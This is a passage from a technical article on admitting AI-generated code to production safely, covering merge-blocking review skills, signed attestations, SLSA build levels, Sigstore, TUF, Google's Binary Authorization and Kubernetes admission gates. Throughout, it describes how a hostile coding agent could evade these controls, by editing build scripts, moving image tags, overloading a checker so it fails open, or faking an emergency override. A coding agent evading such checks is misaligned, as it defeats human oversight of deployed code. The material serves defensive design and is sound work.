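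A new skill can only give advice at first. Before it can block merges, it must run at least three times on the same set of past pull requests, and only findings that recur in most of the runs count. At least 95% of those findings must be correct. One skill scored 45% because it repeatedly flagged routine maintenance as a risk to the whole system, so the company did not let it block merges. Developers can still override a skill that malfunctions.

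Cazalet reports about 77,000 skill runs on more than 14,000 pull requests in 30 days, with developers rejecting under 0.5% of findings as false. These are the company's own figures, and a developer may find it easier to make a suggested fix than to dispute the finding. The figures also cover only the problems that Golden Gate reported, and a skill could meet the 95% standard while missing most of the flaws it was built to find. They therefore support using Golden Gate to refuse code but provide little evidence of whether it could safely approve code.

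### Which changes need a person

Requiring human approval for every change is the simplest policy, and nobody has to decide in advance which changes are dangerous. The main objection is that busy people approve code they haven't read, which leaves a record of a review that never happened. But the workload at He and colleagues' firm wasn't obviously impossible. Forty-four pull requests a month is about two per working day, and the median one changed 61 lines. If all developers reviewed as many changes as they wrote, each change could get one human review. A company can also slow its agents to match how fast people can read, if it will give up some of the extra output.

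A policy based on risk concentrates people's attention where mistakes would do the most harm. One recommendation is that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review. Google already allows looser rules for some services that can't reach sensitive data. But a harmful change can look harmless. A function that formats dates may run in the same process as the code that holds customers' records, so a hidden branch in that function could do as much damage as one in the records code. A change's risk class should therefore depend on what the running code can reach, and a program outside the code generator's control should assign it.

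For a few narrow classes of change, a program can do better than a person. A reviewer has nothing to add if a program confirms that reformatting left the compiled output identical. SLSA allows organisations to give a "trusted robot" a permanent exception to two-person review, and one of its examples is Dependabot, which proposes updates to libraries. Dependabot also illustrates the strongest objection to automatic approval, because an update may change one version number but bring in thousands of lines that nobody at the company has read. An attacker who knows which changes skip review can also try to write a harmful change that qualifies.

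SLSA requires that nobody can unilaterally influence a trusted robot's identity or code. A coding agent might technically meet this condition, but one person's prompt can still determine what it writes. It is safer to exempt changes from review when a program can fully check them, regardless of who or what submitted them.

The risk-based policy seems the most practical, provided that automatic approval stays rare. The table below is a proposal for applying it, not an existing standard or a tested policy. A reviewer counts only if they neither prompted nor steered the agent. Changes to comments don't qualify for automatic approval, because another agent might later read a comment as an instruction.

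| Kind of change | Proposed approval | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reformatting | A program | Comments are unchanged and the compiled output is identical |
| New tests that leave existing tests alone | A model, with people checking a sample | The tests run without access to passwords or keys |
| Code that can't reach customer data or credentials | One person | A program outside the generator's control has confirmed the class |
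| A regenerated scoring function | One person | The protocol is unchanged and the candidate passes the withheld tests |
| A library update | One person | The new version has passed the company's dependency checks |
| Code that handles customer data or credentials, including the fetching code | Two people, one of them a code owner | Any later commit cancels both approvals |
| The protocol, validators, existing tests, build settings or reviewer instructions | Two people, one of them responsible for the protocol | The change contains no production code, and the gate judges it by the old rules |
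| Anything the program can't classify | Two people | The change stays out until both approve |

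## Tying the verdict to the exact code

An approval covers only the version the reviewers read, and a test result only the version the validators ran, but a different version can easily reach production. Suppose the fraud team's validators test a container image called `fraud-scorer:stable`. The word after the colon is a *tag*, a label that anyone with write access to the image store can move to another image. On Monday, the image behind the tag passes every check. On Tuesday, the coding agent pushes a new build and a script moves the tag to it. On Wednesday, an engineer deploys `fraud-scorer:stable`, and the company is running code that nobody has tested, although the dashboard shows a pass under that name. An attacker with write access could also move the tag deliberately.

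The remedy is to attach the verdict to the image's bytes instead of its name, sign the verdict together with the rules and tools that produced it, and check all of this immediately before the image runs.

### Hashing the image

SHA-256, the usual hash function for this purpose, turns any file into a 256-bit digest. If the agent changes one byte of the image, the digest changes. Finding a second image with the same digest as an existing one would take around 2^256 attempts. A hostile generator has an easier task, because it can vary both a harmless image and a harmful one until their digests match. That takes around 2^128 attempts, or over ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second.

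Older hash functions are weaker, and in 2017 researchers published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest. Most Git repositories still identify commits by SHA-1, although Git now detects the known attack. A gate that must resist a hostile generator shouldn't rely on the commit identifier alone.

One image name can also refer to an index, which has its own digest and lists a separate image for each type of processor. If the validators test the Intel image but sign the index's digest, their signature also covers an untested ARM image. They should sign the digest of the image they tested.

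The digest doesn't cover settings supplied at deployment. If the scorer reads its threshold for declining payments from an environment variable, an engineer can switch off all declines without changing the image. The team should either build such settings into the image or hash and sign them too.

### The fraud scorer's evidence record

A digest doesn't show that anyone checked the image, because the generator can compute digests too. He and Yu define the evidence for an admission as

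*E* = *H*(*P*, *I*, *V*, *R*, *t*),

where *P* is the protocol, *I* the implementation, *V* the validators and their versions, *R* the results, and *t* the time, environment and origin. They allow *H* to be either a digest or a signed attestation. A gate needs the signed attestation, since a plain digest ties the five items together without establishing who vouched for them.

Their example record for the fraud scorer contains all of these items except a full account of the image's origin. The table shows how a deployment check could use each field.

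| Attempted substitution | Field that exposes it | What the check compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| A different image | Artifact digest | The digest of the image about to run |
| A weaker protocol | Protocol digest | The digest of the protocol now in force |
| An outdated validator | Validator names and versions | The versions the team accepts today |
| An old approval | Time of issue | The maximum age the team allows |
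| A forged or edited record | Issuer and signature | A public key the check already trusts |

The protocol's digest matters even though the record also gives a version number, 1.0.0. Someone could add a network address to the file without changing the version number, but the digest would change.

The record is weaker on validators because it identifies the property checker only as version 0.9.1, without a digest of the program, and so can't distinguish the original from a modified copy that still reports 0.9.1. The protocol's digest covers the list of approved validators, but the team fixes that list when it seals the protocol. If someone later finds that version 0.9.1 skips a rule, its old verdicts stay valid until the team issues a new protocol or gives the deployment check a list of versions to refuse.

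Old approvals are the hardest to deal with. An attacker can't *replay* a record (present it again) for a different image, because the digests won't match. But suppose the team finds a flaw in May's scorer and replaces it in July. An attacker who redeploys May's image with May's record has a matching digest, a valid signature and a true verdict. The record has no expiry date, and its time of issue helps only if the check enforces a maximum age. A 30-day limit would stop the attacker, but it would also refuse the current scorer if a machine restarted 31 days after the scorer's approval. The record also doesn't specify where the image may run, so someone could use an approval meant for a test environment in production.

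The deployment check has to look up the tag once, verify the digest it finds, and start the image by that digest. If it verifies the tag and the machine then fetches the tag again, someone can point the tag to a different image in between.

### Linking approval, build and test

Approvals, builds and test results usually come from different tools in different formats. *in-toto*, an open framework for recording the steps that produce software, defines a common format for them. An in-toto statement contains a *subject*, which lists the digests of one or more artifacts, a *predicate*, which is the claim about them, and a label that identifies the type of claim. The verifier matches subjects by digest alone, so renaming an artifact does not affect the match.

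Attested Delivery's *Production Readiness Attestation Gates* (2026), a draft guide based on the official documentation, separates checking the signature from deciding whether the signed claim is good enough. The same small program can therefore check the signatures on reviews, scans and load tests. The record from He and Yu would fit this format as a custom predicate type.

A set of valid statements doesn't show that the steps fit together, however. Reviewers may have approved one commit while the build platform built another. in-toto addresses this with a *layout*, a file signed by the project's owner that lists the required steps, who may sign for each, and how the output of one step must match the input of the next. For the fraud scorer, it could have three steps:

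1. The reviewers approve a commit and sign the digests of its source files.
2. The build platform signs the digests of the files it received and of the image it produced.
3. The validation service signs the digest of the image it tested, together with the results.

If an agent edits a source file after the approval, the digests from the first two steps no longer match and verification fails. If someone replaces the image after the build, the digests from the build and the test don't match. A layout can also require several signers for one step, and it has an expiry date. The generator signs nothing, so the result depends on the other signers rather than on the generator.

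### What each build level rules out

Reviewers read source code, but the company runs an image built from it, so the gate depends heavily on the build step. *Provenance* is an attestation of which sources, dependencies and build process produced an artifact. SLSA's Build track grades how hard provenance is to forge, with Level 3 the highest. The Source track, which covers code review, has four levels.

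| Level | Requirement | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing | Any substitution |
| 1 | Provenance exists, possibly unsigned | Some honest mistakes, such as building from a commit that isn't in the official repository | Anyone can forge the provenance |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Undetected changes to the artifact or its provenance after the build | Build steps may reach the signing credentials or tamper with another build |
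| 3 | The platform isolates builds and keeps the signing key away from their steps | Tampering by one build with another, or theft of the key by a build step, unless the attacker finds a serious flaw in the platform | Harmful source code or dependencies, or a dishonest platform operator |

All of these protections depend on someone checking the provenance.

For generated code, the difference between Levels 2 and 3 matters most. At Level 2, according to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), the verifier has to trust every developer who can influence the build. A coding agent that can edit the build scripts is one of those developers, so the gate depends on trusting the agent whose code it is meant to check. Level 3 should therefore be the minimum wherever a generator can change what happens during a build.

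A verifier also needs expected values to compare the provenance with. SLSA recommends keeping a list of trusted builders and the highest SLSA level to accept from each. The verifier checks the signature, the artifact's digest and the builder's identity. It then compares the source repository and build parameters with their expected values, and rejects any parameters it doesn't recognise. Without these comparisons, an attacker could build a private copy of the fraud scorer's repository on the right platform and get valid provenance for it. Build parameters are almost impossible to check this way if they can contain arbitrary commands, so SLSA suggests keeping the commands in a file in the repository.

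Repeating these checks for every dependency would be slow. SLSA lets a trusted verifier do them once and sign a single result, called a Verification Summary Attestation. This keeps the deployment check small but adds the verifier to the trusted computing base. Someone could also replay an old summary, just as they could replay an old approval.

### Signing without a permanent key

A build platform that signs with a permanent key has to protect it for years. *Sigstore*, an open-source signing service, replaces it with one that the signer uses once:

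1. The release workflow creates a temporary pair of keys and obtains a token that proves its identity from the platform it runs on.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to that identity for about ten minutes.
3. The workflow signs the attestation, records the signature and certificate in a public log called Rekor, and discards the secret key.

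The verifier then checks for an identity, such as the release workflow in the fraud scorer's repository, instead of a particular key. It must require both the right identity and the right token issuer. Anyone with a suitable online account can get a Sigstore certificate, so a check that accepts any valid signature would accept an attacker's.

The certificate has usually expired by the time anyone verifies the signature, so the verifier has to establish that the signing happened within those ten minutes. In Rekor's first version, the time comes from the log's own clock, which the log's operator could alter undetected. The second version relies on a separate timestamp authority. For gates that refuse old evidence, Attested Delivery recommends using either such an authority or a time recorded in the signed claim. If the time comes from the claim, the gate also has to trust the signer's clock.

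Rekor stores its entries in a *Merkle tree*, in which each hash covers the two below it and the top hash covers everything. Proving that a log of a billion entries includes a particular one takes only about 30 hashes. Outsiders can check that each new version of the log extends the last, which makes it hard to remove an entry secretly. But the log accepts signatures made with stolen credentials. The fraud team would discover the theft only by watching the log for signatures in its name that it didn't make. A public log also reveals when a company releases software and which workflow built it, so some companies may prefer a private one.

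### Refusing versions that are out of date

*The Update Framework*, or TUF, is a design for distributing software updates safely even if an attacker controls the download server. Without the signing keys, the attacker can't create a new version, but can offer an old one whose signature is still valid, which is a *rollback*. The attacker can also keep offering the current version after a fix has come out, which is a *freeze*. TUF uses four kinds of signed metadata:

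- **Root** lists the keys for each kind of metadata and how many of them must sign.
- **Targets** lists the digests of the files that clients may install.
- **Snapshot** lists the current version of each targets file, so that an attacker can't combine lists from different dates.
- **Timestamp** identifies the current snapshot and expires quickly, often within a day.

The fraud team could use the targets list to record the images it currently admits. Suppose July's list is version 41, and an attacker offers May's list, version 38, along with May's flawed image. A machine that has already seen version 41 will refuse any lower version. A new machine hasn't seen version 41, but it will refuse May's list because its timestamp has expired. An attacker who withholds new lists can freeze a machine on an old one only until the latest timestamp expires.

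This solves the problem of the machine that restarts on day 31. The approval needs no short expiry, because the frequently renewed timestamp confirms that the image is still on the list. If the team has to go back to June's image in an emergency, it can publish version 42 of the list with that image on it. But if the timestamp service is down for more than a day, machines that fail closed can't start anything.

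He and Yu's design needs similar protection for the evidence it collects after deployment. A monitor adds signed blocks to a ledger, each containing the digest of the previous block. In their example, one block records that the fraud scorer made two feature-store calls for a single request, although the protocol allows only one. Deleting a block from the middle would break the chain, but deleting the most recent block would leave a shorter chain that still looks valid. The team could prevent this by regularly signing the latest block's digest with a short expiry, as TUF does with its snapshot.

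### Who holds the signing keys

If the generator can sign verdicts, it can skip every check in the previous sections. The people responsible for the protocol should hold the keys that authorise changes to it. The build platform should hold the provenance key, and a signing service outside the test environment should hold the key for verdicts.

The signing key must be out of reach of the build and test steps as well as the agent, because those steps run code the agent wrote, and that code could read the key. SLSA's Level 3 therefore requires the platform to keep signing secrets out of the environment that runs the build steps. The platform must also generate or verify nearly every provenance field itself, because protecting the key does little good if the build steps can choose what gets signed.

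Special hardware can stop anyone from copying a key, but an attacker may still be able to get the hardware to sign something. The signing service should accept requests only from the validators and compute the image's digest itself.

Temporary keys don't remove the problem. On 11 May 2026, according to SLSA, attackers published 84 harmful package files on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, under the name of TanStack, which makes JavaScript libraries. Their code got into TanStack's release workflow and read the workflow's identity token from the build machine's memory. That token was enough to get valid Sigstore signatures, even though there was no permanent signing key to steal.

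The SLSA project says the packages had only Level 2 provenance, the highest level that npm's built-in provenance reaches, although several reports described it as Level 3. The project also says a Level 3 platform would have blocked this attack. It has an interest in defending its standard, but the published requirements support it. Level 3 forbids build steps from reaching signing secrets and forbids one build from corrupting files that another will reuse, and the attackers did both. On GitHub, developers can reach Level 3 by signing through a shared workflow that they didn't write. Whoever controls that workflow becomes part of the trusted computing base, so the coding agent must not be able to edit it.

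A thief could do the most damage with the keys that can change the protocol or TUF's root metadata, but teams rarely need these keys, so they can stay offline, with any change requiring two signatures out of three. If each key has a 2% chance of theft in a year and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two is about 0.12%. Keeping all three keys on one laptop would cancel the benefit. The timestamp key has to stay online because it signs every day, but under TUF, a thief who steals it can prolong a freeze but can't add an image to the list.

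### Building it twice

Even at Level 3, the verifier depends on the build platform's operator being honest and competent. A *reproducible build* reduces that dependence. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source, tools and instructions gets exactly the same bytes. The fraud team could build the scorer on its usual platform and on a separate one with different administrators, and have the gate refuse the image unless both builds produce the same digest. According to SLSA, a clean rebuild would have differed from TanStack's poisoned packages.

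Most builds need some work before they produce identical output every time. A compiler may insert the current time or the name of the working directory into its output, and files may go into an archive in a different order. A build may also download whichever version of a library is newest that day, which SLSA permits even at Level 3. Teams fix these problems by setting a constant date, sorting the files, and specifying the exact version and digest of every tool and library. Until they do, the gate will refuse good images because of harmless differences.

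Matching digests show that both platforms built the same image, but that image could still be harmful. If both use the same corrupted compiler or library, they will produce the same corrupted image.

The build also has to start from source code rather than a prompt, because regenerated code may differ. Even a team that treats code as replaceable should keep the generated source, because without it the team can't repeat the build or investigate what went wrong.

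### Correct signatures on harmful code

Suppose the reviewers miss the hidden branch in the fraud scorer's code and merge the change. A Level 3 platform builds the image, a second platform reproduces it, and the validators find nothing wrong. Every signature will be valid, every digest will match, and the provenance will correctly identify the repository, commit and builder. All these checks will pass because the hidden branch was already in the commit before the build.

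Provenance also gives limited information about dependencies. An artifact's SLSA level doesn't depend on the levels of the libraries inside it, and even at Level 3 the list of those libraries may be incomplete. A track for dependencies was still in development when the current version, 1.2, came out (SLSA, 2025).

Provenance also doesn't prove that the output was built from the source in the repository it identifies. A build script can download a finished program and copy it into the image, and the provenance will still identify the repository that contains the script. At every level, SLSA allows the build steps to report the output's digest. This gives an attacker who controls those steps little extra power, because they can already substitute a program through the script. A reviewer could notice the download in the script, which is one reason to require two people to approve changes to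 build settings.

The TanStack attestations also gave the correct repository, workflow and builder, so a check of the expected builder would have passed. Both workflow runs that published harmful packages failed, but SLSA's usual verification tools don't check whether a run succeeded. A gate that refused artifacts from failed runs would have stopped these packages, but it would not stop an attacker who let the run finish normally.

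## Refusing code at deployment

Signatures and attestations keep code out of production only if a program checks them and refuses to run images that lack them. Google has described in detail how it does this on Borg, which runs its services on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines. Borg starts more than four billion containers a week, according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025). People can't approve each one, so they review the rules in advance, and an automatic check called Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) applies them.

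### Google's deployment check

Each service on Borg runs under a *service identity*, which determines what data and which other services it can reach. Google requires the owners of every service to write a policy for its identity, setting out which code and configuration may run under it. A change to the policy needs a review, like any other code change. By default, the policy has three requirements:

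- **Auditable code:** provenance must link the image to human-readable source code, which Google keeps for at least 18 months.
- **Submitted code:** the build must have used source from a specified place in the company's repository, which generally means that someone reviewed it.
- **Submitted configuration:** flags, arguments and other settings must go through the same review as code.

The last requirement would stop an engineer from switching off the fraud scorer's declines with an unreviewed setting, which the image's digest can't prevent.

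None of the defaults requires the code to have passed a test. Google's original announcement mentions tested code as one thing BAB can check for, and a company that deploys generated code should require that check.

When someone asks Borg to start a job, Borg's central controller has BAB compare the job with the policy for its identity. If the job complies, the controller issues it a certificate and Borg starts the job. The job uses the certificate to prove its identity to other services. The check applies even to people and programs with permission to deploy the service.

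Google checks at deployment because the same code can run in several places with access to different data, and the build system has no information about where it will run. Services that can't reach sensitive data may have looser policies, including ones that turn BAB off. Other services can get exceptions in rare cases, with a justification. Google gives no figures for how many services have exceptions or how often BAB refuses a job, so its account of the design doesn't show how well it works.

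### Why Google withholds the identity

Google withholds the certificate a service needs to prove its identity, instead of only blocking the usual command for starting the service. An engineer with a direct login to a server could start an untested fraud scorer by hand, and BAB would never examine it. But the program couldn't prove that it was the fraud scorer, so the feature store could refuse its requests. BAB doesn't have to detect every way of starting a program if it controls something the program needs to reach customers' data.

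This also limits what a coding agent can do with the permissions of a service it can deploy. An agent that can deploy the fraud scorer still can't give the scorer's permissions to code that BAB has refused.

The protection works only if every service that holds data requires the certificate. It also fails if an attacker copies the certificate from a running job, or if an admitted program loads an unchecked plug-in, because the plug-in acts under the program's identity. A program without a certificate can still use up the machine's processor time or attack other programs on the machine, which only run-time limits can prevent.

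### Daily re-checks and emergencies

A running image may stop complying when the team tightens a policy, so BAB compares running jobs with the latest policies at least once a day. It also finds jobs that someone started through the emergency procedure. BAB notifies the service's owners but doesn't stop the job, so a bad job could run for a day before anyone hears about it, and longer if the owners are slow to act.

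A stricter design would issue certificates that last a few hours and renew them only for jobs that still comply. A noncompliant job would then lose its access automatically, but so would any healthy service that a faulty policy wrongly rejected.

In an emergency, a developer can override BAB with a special flag and a written justification. The override also lets Google deploy code when BAB itself has failed. BAB logs the justification with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the identity. Google doesn't mention requiring a second person's approval, so these safeguards mainly help the company discover misuse afterwards. That may be too late if the code has already leaked customers' records. An agent can also write a plausible justification, so the override should require a login that only a person can use.

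Google last updated this account in May 2024 and warns that its systems may change. In November 2025, Lees and Chuvakin described the same basic approach, but their article switches between describing the internal system and the similar product that Google sells to cloud customers. It is therefore good evidence that Google still checks code at deployment, but not that details such as the daily re-check are unchanged.

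### One request to Kubernetes

Most companies can't use Borg, but many use Kubernetes, an open-source orchestrator. It runs containers in *Pods*, groups of one or more containers that start together on one machine. Suppose the fraud team's pipeline asks Kubernetes to create a Pod for a new version of the scorer. The request goes to the *API server*, the program that handles changes to the cluster, and passes through five stages, according to the Kubernetes documentation:

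1. **Authentication:** the API server establishes who sent the request.
2. **Authorization:** it checks whether that sender may create Pods in this *namespace*, a named division of the cluster.
3. **Mutating admission:** programs can change the request, for example by replacing an image's tag with its digest.
4. **Validating admission:** programs can accept or refuse the request but not change it, and one refusal is enough to end it.
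5. **Storage:** the API server checks the format of the request and saves it. Kubernetes then assigns the Pod to a machine, which fetches the image and runs it.

An agent using the pipeline's credentials would pass the first two stages with any image. The signature check belongs in the fourth stage, because if it ran in the third, another program could replace the image after the check had approved it.

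Admission control doesn't check requests that only read data, so it can't stop an agent from reading a password that its account has permission to see. It also can't stop a *static Pod*, which a machine runs from a file on its own disk. The machine then sends a record of the Pod to the API server, but refusing that record doesn't stop the Pod, so anyone who can write the file can bypass admission control.

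Withholding the identity would help here too. Version 1.37, which Kubernetes (2026) announced in August, includes stable support for issuing certificates to Pods through a *signer*, a program the administrator chooses. A team could write a signer that checks an image's attestations before issuing a certificate, and have the feature store refuse any Pod without one. That would come close to Google's design, although the team would have to build the check itself.

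### Which program checks the signature

Kubernetes has built-in validating policies, short expressions that the API server evaluates against each request. They can require an image to have a digest and come from the company's store, but they can't fetch its signature because they can't call other services. Fetching the signature requires a *webhook*, a separate server that the API server calls during admission.

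Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* describes a webhook for refusing code at deployment, which its developers still list as under active development. It checks signatures and attestations, applies rules to the attestations' contents, and replaces image tags with digests. SUSE's *Sigstore host capabilities* shows how Kubewarden, another policy tool, can check the signature of every image in a Pod.

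Kyverno and Gatekeeper enforce broader rules about what may run in a cluster. Kyverno's *Kubernetes Admission Controllers* gives examples such as requiring memory limits. Kyverno can also verify image signatures, while Gatekeeper needs a separate service for this.

The Kubernetes project recommends built-in policies where they are sufficient, because they need no extra server. InfoQ (2026) reports that built-in policies for changing requests became generally available in version 1.36. A sensible division is to use built-in policies for simple rules about the request and a webhook only for signatures and attestations.

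An administrator, or an agent with an administrator's rights, can delete the configuration of either kind of check, because the API server normally stores it as ordinary objects in the cluster (Kubernetes, 2026). The checks are also missing while a new cluster starts up. Kubernetes now lets operators keep policies in files on the API server's disk instead. The API server loads these files before it accepts any requests and refuses to start if one is invalid. A policy on disk can also forbid anyone to delete the webhook's configuration through the API. This protection requires that the agent cannot write to that disk. The feature is fairly new, having reached beta in version 1.37.

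### One policy and three images

The fraud team could adopt this policy for its production namespace:

The deployment system should start a container only if the request identifies its image by digest, the build platform has signed provenance for that digest, and the validation service has signed a passing result for that digest under version 2 of the protocol. It should refuse the request if any of these checks can't finish.

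Suppose three images arrive after the team has tightened the protocol from version 1 to version 2:

- **The compliant image** has provenance and a passing result under version 2. Both signatures are valid for its digest, so the gate admits it.
- **The unsigned image** came from an engineer's laptop. It may contain exactly the same source code, but the gate refuses it because it has no provenance.
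- **The outdated image** has valid provenance and a genuine passing result, but under version 1. The gate refuses it until the validation service has tested it against version 2.

A badly configured gate is more likely to admit the outdated image than any other. If the team configures Sigstore's policy-controller to require only that an attestation exists, it won't check the protocol version. The team has to add a rule that compares the protocol's digest in the attestation with the digest of version 2.

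Another easy mistake is to list the build platform and the validation service as two accepted signers in one policy. The policy-controller treats signers within a policy as alternatives, so it could admit an untested image on provenance alone. If the team instead writes two policies that cover the image, one for each signer, the image has to satisfy both.

Kubernetes checks a Pod when a request creates it, so tightening the policy doesn't stop the scorer already running. But if the scorer's machine fails later, Kubernetes will try to create a replacement Pod from the old image, and the gate will refuse it. Before the gate requires version 2, the team should therefore test the current image against it and replace the image if it fails.

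Unlike BAB, Kubernetes admission doesn't repeat the check later. A small program could check the digests of all running images against the current policy each day and alert the owners of any that fail. It would also find images started before the gate existed.

### Tags and exempt namespaces

Identifying an image by tag is risky even after the Pod has passed the gate. Under one common setting, the machine looks up the tag again whenever a container restarts. If someone has moved the tag, the container can restart with different code, without a new admission request, because the Pod already exists. The built-in policy should therefore refuse any request that still has a tag after the third stage.

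The gate has to exempt some namespaces. Kubernetes keeps its own components in `kube-system`, and Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends that webhooks avoid that namespace. Cisco warns that if a webhook covers it, one failed call can keep system components from starting and bring down the whole cluster. But anyone who can create Pods in an exempt namespace can run unsigned images there, so a coding agent's account must not have that permission. A built-in policy could still require images in `kube-system` to come from approved stores. It has no separate server that can fail, though a badly written rule could block a system component.

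Less obvious exemptions come from labels. By default, the policy-controller checks only namespaces that have a particular label, so a new namespace is unprotected until someone adds the label. Administrators can instead have it check every namespace except those with an exclusion label, which is safer as long as ordinary users can't add that label. Kubernetes webhooks can also be set to check only objects with certain labels, but this is a poor basis for a security gate because the person or agent creating a Pod usually writes its labels too.

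### When the checker is down

By default, the API server refuses a request if a webhook returns an error or doesn't respond within 10 seconds, according to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*. An administrator can choose to let the request through instead, which is called *failing open*.

Defaults vary between tools, so the team should check them. KEDA's *Admission Webhooks* lists failing open as the default for version 2.13 of KEDA, a tool that adjusts how many copies of a service run. In the Kubernetes documentation, the example for an older image-checking feature is configured to allow every image when the checker fails. A team that copied this example would have a gate that worked in ordinary tests but let every image through during a checker outage.

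Failing open also gives an attacker a way in. A hostile agent could send the checker enough requests to slow its answers beyond the time limit, and then deploy code without forging a signature.

Failing closed prevents this, but the company can't deploy, add copies of a service or replace failed ones while the checker is down. Pods already running keep running, so a fraud scorer with several healthy copies would probably survive a short outage. A longer outage could be serious, especially if the fix has to pass the checker too. SysEleven, a hosting provider, has seen failing webhook calls congest the API server so badly that unrelated requests timed out, including attempts to repair the problem.

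If the checker runs in the cluster and checks its own namespace, Kubernetes can't replace the last copy if it fails, because nothing is left to approve the new Pod. The usual solution is to exempt that namespace from the check and tightly restrict who can write to it.

Kubernetes (2022) suggests failing closed for critical controls and open for lesser ones. For the fraud scorer, the signature check should fail closed. The step that replaces tags with digests can fail open, because the built-in policy will still refuse any tag that remains. Running several copies of the checker reduces downtime. If each copy is down 1% of the time and the failures are independent, three copies would all be down at once for about half a minute a year, but one bad configuration change could disable all of them together.

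### An emergency override for Kubernetes

A gate that fails closed needs an override. In one of the two methods that the Kubernetes documentation describes, the person deploying adds an *annotation*, a short note attached to the Pod, with the words "break-glass" and perhaps a ticket number. Kubernetes doesn't validate annotations, and its example request to the image checker doesn't include the user's name. The checker would therefore have to look up the ticket in a system that agents can't write to. Otherwise, any agent that can create a Pod could claim an emergency.

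The second way is to give a few people a special permission and have the API server skip the webhook for their requests. This is safer because Kubernetes checks the permission itself. It also works when the webhook is down. But a skipped webhook can't log or report anything, so the team needs alerts from Kubernetes' audit log to match the notices that Google sends.

The permission to override the check applies only to the account that sends each request. Teams usually create a *Deployment*, which tells Kubernetes to keep a set number of identical Pods running, and Kubernetes creates those Pods under its own account. An engineer could therefore override the check on the Deployment and still have the Pods refused. The team should rehearse the override before an emergency to find out whether engineers would have to create the Pods directly.

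### Introducing the gate in stages

Turning on enforcement for an existing cluster all at once could block many working services that lack signatures. Google began with monitoring only. According to Lees and Chuvakin, this revealed problems such as outdated software, but the operations team then spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now usually monitors only long enough to check that the rules are right.

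A team with existing services could use the stages below. The conditions for moving on are suggestions, not an established standard.

| Stage | What happens to a non-compliant image | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Audit only | It runs, and the gate logs the violation | Every production image complies or has an owner and a date for fixing it, and the log correctly flags test images that are unsigned or outdated |
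| Warn | It runs, and whoever deployed it gets a warning | A full release cycle passes with no warnings about images that should comply, and staff have rehearsed a checker outage and the override |
| Enforce in one namespace | The gate refuses it | For two weeks, people confirm that every refusal was correct and none came from a checker failure |
| Enforce everywhere | The gate refuses it | The gate stays on, with daily re-checks |

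The audit stage needs a fixed end date, or the team may keep collecting violations without ever blocking one. Warnings go back to whoever sent the request. If that is a script or a coding agent, a person might never read them, so they should also go to the person responsible for the service.

During the first two stages, the webhook should fail open so that a fault in it doesn't interrupt production. It should fail closed in each namespace once enforcement starts there. Kubernetes records whether a refusal came from the policy or from an error in calling the webhook, which the team needs to know for the third condition.

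A team can also introduce the rules gradually. Lees and Chuvakin recommend enforcing build provenance first, then adding other attestations. Starting with provenance would let the fraud team keep images built on laptops out of production while it was still correcting the protocol. However, until the team also required a passing result from the validation service, the gate would admit anything the official pipeline built, including a scorer that had failed its tests.

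## Confining code during checks and after admission

Most tests run the candidate code, so a gate that admits only tested code still has to run untested code. A *sandbox* is an environment that limits what a program can reach, and the fraud team needs one both during checks and after admission.

The validation service needs a sandbox because without one, a candidate has the same access as its test machine. A hostile scorer could alter its own results, leave behind files that affect the next candidate, or send out the withheld fraud records. The sandbox can also provide evidence by recording every forbidden connection or file write the candidate attempts.

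Production needs a sandbox because admitted code may still be wrong. Live traffic brings loads, failures and hostile inputs that the checks did not cover, so He and Yu treat admission evidence as valid only for the conditions of the test. The team should test candidates in the same kind of sandbox that production uses. In He and Yu's example, the scorer's 95th-percentile latency was 61 milliseconds against a limit of 75. If the team had measured that latency without a sandbox, adding one that slowed requests by more than 23% would break the limit.

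A program affects things outside itself mainly by writing to memory it shares with other code or by making a *system call*, which asks the operating system to do something such as open a file or send data. Sandboxes differ in where they intercept these actions and in what must work correctly to keep the program confined.

### Software fault isolation

Operating systems normally run each program as its own process, with memory that other processes can't access. This separation slows down code that constantly exchanges data with other programs. Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993), in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, measured a round trip between two processes at about 205 microseconds on a DECstation computer, compared with 0.1 microseconds for an ordinary function call. Their alternative, *software fault isolation*, keeps the untrusted code in the same process but adds instructions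 that confine it to a fixed region of memory. A round trip then took as little as 1.1 microseconds.

All addresses in the region begin with the same bits. Suppose they are 32-bit addresses starting with the hexadecimal digits 2A. Before any write whose address isn't known in advance, the added instructions replace the first eight bits of the address with 2A. A write to 7F001234 therefore goes to 2A001234, where it can damage only the untrusted code's own data. The added instructions confine jumps in the same way, but to a separate region for code.

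The untrusted code could jump past the added instructions, straight to the write. To keep such a jump from writing outside the region, the write takes its address from a register that only the added instructions may change, so the register always holds an address inside the region. A verifier confirms this when the program loads, so the host doesn't have to trust the compiler. This verification is much simpler than eBPF's, which must work out what addresses a program could use, because it only has to confirm that the right instructions precede each uncertain access.

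When Wahbe and colleagues confined only writes and jumps, programs ran 4.3% slower on average. Confining reads as well raised the average slowdown to 21.8% on the DECstation and 17.6% on a DEC Alpha. The higher figures are more relevant to generated code that runs near customers' records, because code whose reads are not confined can read any passwords in the process's memory.

Whether the method saves time depends on how often the code crosses the boundary. Wahbe and colleagues give the saving over separate processes as

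(1 − *r*)*t*_c − *h* *t*_d,

where *t*_c is the share of time spent crossing between processes, *r* is the new crossing time divided by the old, *h* is the slowdown of the untrusted code, and *t*_d is the share of time spent in that code. Suppose crossings take 10% of the time and untrusted code takes 50%. With the DECstation figures, *r* is about 0.005. Confining writes and jumps then saves 7.8% of the running time, but confining reads as well loses about 1%.

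### Native Client and its successor

McCamant and Morrisett point out in *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture* that the 1993 technique was designed for processors with simple, regular instructions. On the x86 processors in most PCs and servers, instructions vary in length, so if a program jumps into the middle of one, the processor may execute a different, forbidden instruction.

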